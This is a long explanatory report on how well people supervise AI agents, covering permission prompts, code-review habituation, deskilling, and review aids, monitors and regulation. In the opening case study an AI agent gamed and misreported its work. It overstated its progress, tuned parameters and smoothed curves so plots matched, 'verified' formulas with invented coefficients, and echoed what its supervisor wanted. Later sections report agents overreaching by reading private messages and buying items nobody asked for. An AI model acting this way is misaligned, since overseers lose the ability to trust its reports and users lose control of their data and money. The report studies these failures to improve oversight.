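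He then had Claude work through a plan of 102 tasks and write up each one in a separate file. He caught the first problem by comparing Claude's progress with the plan. Claude had reported that it was ready for the second stage after finishing only 7 of the 14 tasks in the first. After three days it had produced a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The draft soon looked professional, and Schwartz found the serious faults only when he read it closely.

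The last column of the table is an inference from his account about what the paper would have contained without his corrections.

| Fault | How Schwartz noticed | What Claude did when told | What readers would have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had copied the central formula from a different physical system | Hours of checking | Derived the missing part and recalculated the results | A wrong formula underlying all the later results |
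| It had dropped one source of uncertainty and smoothed the curve | The plot looked too good | Produced a correct plot after many cross-checks | Invented margins of error |
| It had adjusted parameters to make plots match | A term containing ln(3) seemed wrong | Replied that it had been "masking the problem" and started debugging | Agreement between theory and simulation that proved nothing |
| It had "verified" formulas using invented coefficients | The coefficients were not in the paper | Conceded that this was no verification | False reassurance about the formulas |
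| It had asserted a linear relation without deriving it | The set-up seemed wrong | Started again and found that the relation was quadratic | An error in one of the main ingredients |

The correction of the central formula is the clearest example of repairing a cause. The formula splits a hard calculation into simpler parts, and Claude got one of them wrong. Schwartz didn't spot the error right away because the formula looked natural. He eventually told Claude in two sentences that the part describing particles moving in nearly the same direction was wrong and that it had to derive that part from first principles. Claude then fixed it. The prompt was easy to write, but Schwartz needed hours to be sure what it should say.

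Asking Claude to check its own work was not enough. It tended to stop after finding one error, and after a few days it stopped reporting errors, although the central formula was still wrong. When pressed repeatedly, it sometimes gave the answer Schwartz seemed to want. Models also often accept wrong corrections. Specific tests worked better. Schwartz told Claude to run his field's standard cross-checks, such as checking whether the result reduces to known ones in simple limits, and each revealed mistakes. GPT and Gemini also caught some errors when he had them check the calculations, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

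The correct final plot looked so much like the faked one that a reader of the published paper could not have told them apart by eye. A journal's referee might not have spent hours on the central formula.

After 110 drafts, the paper came out on 5 January 2026. Schwartz estimates that the paper would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a graduate student. By his estimates, he worked roughly six to eleven times as fast supervising Claude as he would have alone.

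Schwartz's case shows that a polished draft can pass the agent's own checks with its central formula wrong, and that an expert can get the agent to correct it through written feedback alone. One case can't show how often either happens. Schwartz picked a problem to suit the experiment and knows the field unusually well, so a less expert supervisor might have published the first draft. The number of errors he missed is also unknown, because his own judgement is the main evidence that the final version is right.

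It also describes a model that is now a year old. In another physics project that Anthropic (2026) describes, GPT-5.2 found a general formula that the human authors had not, and a version of the model proved it in about 12 hours. GPT-6 Astra later got a near-perfect score on *TheoPhysEval*, but those problems were much shorter than Schwartz's, which would have taken him months. The score therefore doesn't show how much supervision a project like his would need today.

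## How attention and skill change with long use

Schwartz still found faults after dozens of drafts, but he worked for only two weeks, on a problem he had chosen himself. The accountant who supervises an invoice agent every working day may read the fiftieth prompt less closely than the fifth. After a year of approving matches, she may also be worse at matching invoices herself. A break or a warning can restore attention, but rebuilding lost skill takes practice.

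### Permission prompts

People approve many unwanted actions even before they have time to get tired. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 113 people without a software background spent about 11 minutes supervising an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and personal errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven overreached, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

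One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight actions through, and people decided on the other ten, including all seven that overreached. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and opening private information.

| Design | Prompts per person | Overreaching prompts that people approved | Overreaching actions that ran |
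|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| AI model decides which actions need approval | 10 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action individually did. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent the decision back to a prompt, where they usually approved the action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, people had approved 133 at a prompt, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions and no useful ones, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

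The approval rates of 40 and 67 per cent don't show that writing rules made people more permissive at the prompt. Suppose six of ten people would let an assistant read their messages and four never would. If all ten see the prompt, 60 per cent approve. If they can set rules first, the four choose "never" and see no prompt, so 100 per cent of those who see it approve. Either way, the assistant reads the same six people's messages.

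This selection can't explain the whole gap, because the last column of the table counts every overreaching action, whether or not anyone saw a prompt for it, and the gap there is still 20 points. Yan recruited some extra people for the rules group only, but the adjusted gap was 25 points among the 94 participants from the initial random assignment. The design with rules therefore probably let more overreach through, though the experiment can't show which feature of the design was responsible.

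Some of the overreach was also harmless or even welcome. When people had to approve every action, 88 per cent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked for the call. It is harder to excuse that people in the rules group, when prompted, approved 24 of 56 actions that they had said beforehand the assistant should never take.

### From the first prompt to the fiftieth

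Yan's session was too short to show whether people become less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test, in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent in a practice environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through the session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

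Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quick clickers from the start, so part of that fall may reflect who they were rather than the effect of the prompts. They also had no code of their own to lose, so people working on real projects might refuse more. That doesn't explain the fall, though, because they had none to lose at the start of the session either. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

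In everyday use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. We can infer little from this figure alone, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful user would approve them too. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes. Plans give people more to disagree with, but the contrast suggests that users haven't simply stopped reading what the agent shows them.

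Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

### Neglect or a better strategy?

Users hand over more control as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic looked at people who signed up after 19 September 2025. The Decoder reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users.

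Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. A less favourable interpretation is that users have grown tired of checking, and their extra interruptions only partly make up for what they no longer see.

The figures fit both readings. Interruptions would rise even if people were no more watchful, because people who auto-approve actions can't refuse a bad one at a prompt and have to interrupt it instead. The figures also don't show whether people interrupted the right actions. Anthropic adds that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may just be changing a setting they never wanted. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by February 2026 had run about five a day, so they are a poor guide to the ordinary user.

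In the survey of developers for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69.2 per cent of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary. But 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6 per cent said they approved them by default. Respondents may have under-reported their carelessness.

Giving up approvals is easier to defend when a mistake can be caught and undone afterward. If the invoice agent matches an invoice to the wrong order, the accountant can stop it a minute later and undo the match. A payment or a deletion may be complete before she notices, so the approval prompt is her only chance to prevent it. If users really do refuse only about one dangerous command in seven, switching the prompts off gives up less protection than it seems, but interrupting the agent won't replace that protection where the damage is instant.

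Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers and found that, of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users both hear about more incidents and face more prompts.

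Users may approve a bad action because they are tired, but also because the prompt doesn't make clear what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. One prompt, for example, was for permission to run a set-up script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Because the study covers only reports of mishandled files, it can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

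Habitual approvals can also mislead software that learns from them. If a tool treats the accountant's fifty quick approvals as a preference when she was only tired, it may stop asking her about such actions. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a similar loop in training, where poor oversight reinforces itself because developers use people's feedback to improve the model.

### Seven months of code review

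Approving a finished code change is a bigger decision than approving a single command. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who submitted a total of 11,429 reviews of code from AI agents on public software projects over seven months in 2025. The researchers ordered each person's reviews from first to last and divided them into ten equal stages.

Reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of AI-written changes in the first stage and 42.4 per cent in the last. Their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

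Reviewers may have approved more of the agents' code because it got better, since all of the main agents received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they could not rule this out. They found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which suggests that better agents were not the whole explanation. But reviewers can also learn which jobs to give an agent and how to describe them, which would improve the code as they gained experience.

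Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also wrote fewer comments. They argue that a reviewer whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more but inspect as closely as before. Comments are a doubtful measure of inspection, because people mostly comment when they find something to question. Better code would attract fewer comments even from someone who read every line. The median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes the time the code spent waiting in a queue.

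Even at the last stage, reviewers approved fewer than half of the changes. The study is good evidence that reviewers' behaviour changed, but weak evidence that they missed more errors.

### The work of checking

Checking an AI's output takes effort, and the effort builds up during a session. In *When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 60 people did three Python programming tasks. The experiment compared working without AI to using the same language model in three ways: suggestions inside the code, a chat window, and a structured form for requests. The model didn't change, so differences between the three came from how people worked with it.

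AI help lowered the workload, made people faster and improved the correctness of their code. But stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and Fan and colleagues attribute part of the rise to the work of verification. They estimated that work with an index built from traces of each person's activity:

- how often the code failed
- how long it took to get a first version to run
- how much code the person rewrote
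- how often they paused
- how often they switched between activities

In the statistical analysis, this index accounted for part of the increase in stress and fatigue. It may not measure verification alone, because people also pause, rewrite and produce failing code when a task is hard. The experiment used small tasks with known answers, mostly in one session, so it can't show how tired someone would be after a week of supervising an agent.

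*When Help Hurts* found a lower workload with AI, but *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found a higher one when people had to understand existing code. The increase occurred with both short and long pieces of code, and familiarity with the programming language did not reduce it.

The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. AI takes over part of the job of writing a program, but someone who has to understand a program must still read it herself and also compare the AI's explanation with her own understanding. Supervising an agent is closer to understanding a program, at least for a person who really checks. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* also points out that AI assistants are designed to feel effortless, so people may not notice how much attention they are using.

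Workers in other jobs report something similar. Harvard Business Review's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), based on a survey of 1,488 US workers, links some patterns of AI use, including intensive oversight, to mental fatigue, and others to less burnout. A survey like this can't show whether tired supervisors miss more errors. The strongest sign that they do is still the fall from 17 to 5 per cent among Anthropic's testers, but nobody measured how tired those testers were.

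### Colonoscopy after AI

Bainbridge expected operators who supervise a system to lose their skill because they do less of the work themselves. The most discussed evidence of such a loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the video during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who are used to working with AI perform without it. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

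| Period | Examinations without AI | Examinations that found an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before routine AI use | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After routine AI use began | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The share of examinations in which doctors found adenomas fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later examinations, 39 more than they did. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the examinations.

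This was an observational study, so doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists the main alternative explanations, which are that the patients may have changed, the season may have affected the results, or detection may have been falling anyway. A comparison group of doctors who never received the system would have helped test the last two. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

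Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have searched less actively when the system was off because they had become used to waiting for it to mark a spot. They may still have been able to recognise an adenoma, since three months seems a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what one looks like. The detection rate can't distinguish a change in searching from a loss of skill, but the two would call for different remedies. A doctor who has changed how she searches might only need a reminder.

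*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill in this way. However, research by Okumura and colleagues on the same kind of detection system provides evidence on the other side, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this research a reassuring signal. A system that keeps pointing out growths can teach doctors to see them, but some doctors may rely on the marks instead of learning from them.

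### Learning to program with AI

People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill in the first place. In a 2026 experiment, workers completed programming tasks with a Python library new to them and then took a quiz. Those who had used an AI assistant scored significantly lower on understanding the library's concepts, reading code and finding bugs. Programmers need much the same skills to check an agent's work.

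Quiz scores seemed to depend strongly on how people used the assistant. The researchers identified six patterns of use. In three of them, people stayed mentally involved, for example by asking about concepts or checking that they understood code the AI had written. Average scores for those patterns ranged from 65 to 86 per cent. In the other three, people relied on the AI to write or repair the code, and average scores ranged from 24 to 39 per cent.

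People who delegated the whole job finished in 19.5 minutes on average, while the group with the highest quiz score took 24. If the difference in scores came from how people worked, those who delegated saved four or five minutes but learned less than half as much. But people chose their own way of working, and those who asked good questions may have been stronger programmers or more interested in the library. The lower scores among AI users as a whole are firmer evidence than the comparison between ways of working.

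Balepur and colleagues, cited in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found a similar trade-off among students. Coding agents helped the students complete the initial task, but the students understood the code less well. Both studies measured what people had learned soon after the work. A programmer who uses the library every day might catch up, or might keep asking the assistant. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice and found that turning to AI first for information had become settled practice by the second survey.

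### Losing skill and missing errors

Mitchell and colleagues sum up the worry as "oversight degrades the overseer". For skill, the worry is that using AI makes people worse at the task, and so they catch fewer of the AI's errors.

The colonoscopy study and the programming experiments are relevant to the first step. They measured how well people worked or understood the material, not how well they found an AI's mistakes. A doctor who finds fewer adenomas without the AI might still be good at rejecting its false marks.

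Support for the second step comes mostly from comparing different people, such as the advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*, who caught far more silent defects than the beginners. It is reasonable to expect that someone who loses skill will move towards the beginners' rate, but nobody in that experiment lost skill. An expert who is out of practice may also keep a sense of what looks wrong that beginners lack.

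Refusals among Anthropic's testers probably fell because the testers had stopped reading closely. Fifty prompts can't have made professional testers forget what a dangerous command looks like, so the fall is direct evidence about oversight but not about skill.

Experience can also make people better at catching errors. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* improved after they saw which defects they had missed. But a user who approves a bad command often finds out weeks later or not at all.

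An experiment on the whole chain would have to follow the same people for months. Half of a group of accountants could keep reconciling some invoices by hand while the other half only approved the agent's matches. Both halves would then review the same ledger with planted errors, and the difference in their catch rates would show how much the loss of practice had reduced their ability to find errors.

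## Ways to help people catch more errors

Employers can also try to raise the catch rate by changing how people review. The accountant might record her own match before she sees the agent's, or get the documents without the agent's conclusion. This is worthwhile only if the extra errors she catches outweigh the correct entries she wrongly changes and the extra time she spends. Experiments often measure only one or two of these three effects.

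### Answering before the AI does

Cognitive forcing designs make people think for themselves before or while they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs online and analysed data from 199 participants. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

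In one version, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button. The table compares the average result for these three versions with the results when people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and when they had no AI. The middle column is a rough calculation from the other two.

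| Design | Right ingredient when AI was wrong | Right ingredient when AI was right | Right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 67% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing raised the share of the AI's errors that people caught from 8 to 27 per cent, but people who never saw the AI's wrong suggestions did much better. The technique hardly changed overall accuracy, apparently because people also rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have picked the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

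The 5-point loss when the AI was right could be due to chance. If the loss is real, cognitive forcing would lower overall accuracy with a better AI. At the same rates, accuracy would fall by about 4 points if the AI were right 95 per cent of the time.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that the more people trusted or liked a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. User ratings are therefore a poor way to choose between designs.

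People who answer before seeing the AI's answer may still give up a right answer. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), the heart-sound study, found that physicians' own first answers stayed about equally accurate as the AI got worse. But in the last block, when the AI was always wrong, those who answered first ended up right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their confidence in their own judgement had fallen faster than their trust in the AI.

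### Showing evidence without a conclusion

An explanation can help a reviewer spot a flaw in the AI's reasoning, but it can also persuade her that a wrong answer is right. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), by Si, Goyal and colleagues, compared explanations with passages retrieved from sources as aids for checking claims. The explanations helped people except when the explanations were convincingly wrong.

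*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar pattern for people checking an AI's answers against documents. Explanations and retrieved passages both made checking faster without lowering overall accuracy. But people who saw explanations relied on the AI more and caught fewer of its errors, while those who saw passages tended to trust it too little.

The most detailed test is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which people and an AI checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate.

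The AI split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict.

The AI was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences, and individual online workers on 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, while a majority vote of the workers was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Using the workers' vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. (Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off of 62 per cent on the same sentences, so this gain may be slightly too high.)

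They then tested whether the AI could help people with the 280 hard sentences, although it was worse at them than people. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 workers each, saw different parts of the AI's output or none of it. The table shows the accuracy of individual workers in three of the groups. The 45 per cent figure is calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's own accuracy.

| What workers saw | Right when AI was right | Right when AI was wrong | Right overall |
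|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Showing people the full output helped the most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Showing only the search results and quotes helped when the AI was right, did no harm when it was wrong, and was the only design that clearly raised overall accuracy.

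Workers who saw only the evidence had no verdict to review, so they had to decide for themselves. In the accountant's case, the agent would find the invoice, the purchase order and the payment record, but she would still have to match them herself, so she would lose part of the benefit of using it. All the forms of help also made the workers slower than they were without the AI, and those that included evidence added more time than most.

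The benefit also shrank as workers gained practice. When Jain and colleagues collected more votes per sentence from workers who saw the evidence, the combined accuracy of people and AI reached 91.3 per cent. But workers from earlier rounds could take part again, so practice may explain some of that gain. In the final round, when workers were more practised, combined accuracy was 90.3 per cent without help and 90.5 per cent with the evidence. Adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered individual accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent.

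An AI can also withhold its answer when its confidence is low, which is called selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. Withholding answers reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, where a clinician misses a condition the patient has.

### Plans that mark the agent's guesses

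If the accountant knew which parts of the agent's plan were guesses, she could stop a bad matching method before the agent used it. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports interviews with ten software practitioners, five of whom had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One had got used to pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a tool that instructs a coding agent to state the basis for each important assumption in its plan. The basis can be something the agent found in the code, a claim from a named outside source, or a test it plans to run. If there is none, the agent must say so and state what would happen if the assumption were false. For example, an invoice agent that assumed every vendor name was unique would have to state that it had not checked.

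Sixteen developers each used the tool Waypoint to plan one new feature for a bookmark manager and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex to plan another.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise a plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Separate requests, questions and comments | 54 | 83 |
| Of these, about tests or supporting evidence | 6 | 20 |
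| Of these, about what the software must do | 7 | 15 |
| Developers' accepted requests that the agent then followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

Developers asked for more substantial changes with Waypoint, and the agents carried out more of what they had agreed to. But review time more than doubled while the number of comments and requests rose by about half, so some of the increase may reflect the longer review. The labels may also have mattered less than the ability to comment on a particular line. Developers could reject an assumption directly, but Felder and colleagues list no such rejections among the developers' interventions, though some of the written comments may have challenged an assumption.

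The study can't show whether Waypoint raises the catch rate, because the researchers planted no faults in the plans. The agents implemented all 32 accepted plans, and every result passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour. The 16 versions built without any plan also passed, so the tests were too easy to reveal a benefit from review. One version made with ordinary plan mode passed even though the agent had left out the planned web and mobile changes.

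Developers did no better on a comprehension quiz after using Waypoint, but they were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan (3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38). That extra confidence may have been justified if the plans were better, but it could make developers review the code less carefully if the plans only looked better.

### Critics, monitors and invented faults

A second AI can also look for faults and report them to the reviewer. An early example was CriticGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 to find bugs in code written by language models. According to Jain and colleagues, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Its developers also reported that a more thorough critic invents more faults. If the accountant acts on an invented fault, she makes a false correction.

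One possible safeguard is debate, in which the AI argues for both answers and the person decides. Jain and colleagues tried a simple version in their fact-checking experiment. People were right 64.9 per cent of the time with debate and 67.3 per cent without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Debate did not make them follow wrong verdicts more often. Participants had a lot of text to read and may have ignored it. Earlier research suggests that debate helps only when the AI has information that the person lacks.

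A more modest monitor can point to a decision and the evidence behind it and leave the judgement to the person. Sun and colleagues tested their monitors without people reviewing the alerts. They measured false alarms on 100 real coding sessions, half of which contained a decision the user needed to know about. The table shows the results when software had grouped the evidence for the monitor.

| Monitor | Alerts in the 50 sessions that needed one | Alerts in the 50 sessions that did not |
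|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna caught nearly everything because it raised an alert in nearly every session. GLM-5.3 was more selective, but its alerts would still be mostly false if important decisions were rare. If 50 of 1,000 sessions contained one, GLM-5.3 would raise 27 useful alerts and 152 false ones at the rates in the table. With about one useful alert in seven, a developer might stop reading them after a few weeks.

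Grouping the evidence reduced false alarms for all three monitors on these sessions, and for GLM-5.3 the rate fell from 36 to 16 per cent. But better evidence may not be enough. When Sun and colleagues examined the monitors' failures on real sessions, they found that the relevant events were always in the text the monitor had received, but the monitor had failed to recognise which decision mattered.

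Sun and colleagues also built their method into Codex and ran five research tasks once with it and once without. In one task, Codex added 80 training examples to a classifier and reported that its accuracy had risen from 71.67 to 75 per cent. With the added review, Codex found that eight of the examples came from the data used to measure its accuracy, told the user, and kept the original version.

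In another task, the added review made Codex ask the user whether accuracy or recall (the share of relevant cases found) mattered more. This gave the user control over the decision, but the user chose accuracy, which Codex had assumed in the run without the review.

With one run in each condition, some of these differences could be luck. The researchers also based all five tasks on known failures. The cases show that such a review can expose serious problems, but they don't measure how often it would do so in ordinary work or whether people would respond well to the alerts.

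### Planted errors, bonuses and training

A company can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors in the work they check. If an accountant catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her estimated catch rate is 60 per cent, though the true rate could be from about 40 to 80 per cent. The company then has to remove the eight she missed, and it learns nothing about kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

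Planted errors could also keep reviewers alert when real ones are rare. In the earlier example, where one match in 100 was wrong, only about 15 per cent of matches with an odd date were wrong. If the company added 20 errors with the same pattern to every 1,000 matches, that figure would rise to about 35 per cent, and the accountant would have more reason to check matches with odd dates.

*Looks Fine to Me* offers some support for this idea. The programmers it studied caught more defects after seeing which ones they had missed, though practice may also have helped. Reviewers who expect planted errors may start changing correct entries, so the company should measure false corrections too.

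Making people accountable for accuracy might encourage them to check more carefully, but a financial incentive had limited effect in a study by Jain and colleagues. They offered workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80 per cent of their ratings were right. Without AI help, workers did somewhat better with the bonus on the hard sentences that the AI had got wrong (67.1 per cent right, compared with 61.4 without it), but their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. The bonus also did not stop workers who saw the AI's reasoning from following its wrong verdicts. People who find a wrong explanation convincing may see no reason to check further, even if they want to be right.

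Having to answer to a manager may affect reviewers differently from a bonus. But reviewers who only have to justify their decisions can use the agent's reasons, as most of the analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment did.

The evidence on whether training helps people catch AI errors is incomplete. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* did worse when given flawed advice, even though they had taken an AI course, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites research suggesting that language models help physicians more when the physicians also receive AI training. But physicians could benefit more from good advice without getting better at rejecting bad advice.

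Practice at the task itself looks more promising. Between rounds of the fact-checking experiment, accuracy on the hard sentences rose from 67.3 to 74.1 per cent among workers without AI help. This gain is about as large as the one from showing them evidence. However, some of the workers changed between rounds, and the better ones may have been more likely to return.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

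The European Union's AI Act relies partly on awareness to counter automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing them "to remain aware" of this tendency. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names.

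The duty falls on the provider that develops the system, but the bias occurs in the organisation that uses it. A provider can warn the accountant about automation bias, but her employer decides how many invoices she must check an hour. The Act does require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer relied too much on the AI often requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

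The duty does not apply yet because the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems in listed areas, including education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Providers and organisations that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it.

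There is little evidence that people catch more errors just because they know the AI can make mistakes. Jain and colleagues told workers that the AI could be wrong and put a warning on every fact-check it produced, but workers who saw its reasoning and verdicts still followed many wrong verdicts. The experiment had no group without warnings, so the warnings may still have prevented some errors. A proper test would randomly assign reviewers to receive a warning or not and keep everything else the same.

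Another approach is to tell people which cases to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, one group of physicians saw a colour-coded confidence rating for the model's advice on each case. Confidence scores did not help Jain and colleagues' workers with the hard sentences, but the AI had low confidence in all of those, so the workers could not use the scores to decide which verdicts to doubt. A provider could go beyond a general warning and mark doubtful cases if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

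## Supervised work compared with full automation

If an AI can flag its doubtful cases, an employer might let it handle the rest alone. That would save the reviewer's time, and it would also prevent errors where review introduces more than it corrects. Studies that test the AI both with and without review can show how often that is likely to happen.

### Averages across many experiments

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI than today's language models. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

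When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger one. A reviewer who is better than the AI can often tell which of its answers to change, while a weaker reviewer has to find errors in work that she could not have done as well herself.

Human-AI combinations lost on decision tasks, such as classifying an image, but gained on creation tasks, such as writing. One possible reason is that a writer can keep the good parts of a draft and improve the rest, whereas someone making a decision usually has to accept the AI's answer or replace it.

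*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. Later evidence doesn't support the explanation that people were learning to work with AI. *AutoAnalysis*, the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, included only experiments with generative AI and found an average shortfall of 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The original and updated estimates are too uncertain to show that the problem has grown.

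Both figures probably overstate the loss slightly because they compare the combination with whichever scored higher alone, the person or the AI. When the two are about equally good, the higher score is partly due to luck.

The update also slightly changes the results for creation tasks. People and AI now perform about equally well on them when working alone, while AI is clearly ahead on decision tasks. Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

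### Diagnosis trials

Medical research gives a similar result. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians working with AI rarely do better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies of clinicians working with language models. Clinicians using a model did not always outperform the model alone. The models improved the quality of medical documents, but about 26 to 36 per cent of the output contained factual errors, so a careful reader had much to correct.

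The table compares doctors and AI in two trials from 2026.

| Task | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology questions | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Written cases, AI consulted second | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Written cases, AI consulted first | 75% | 85% | 87% |

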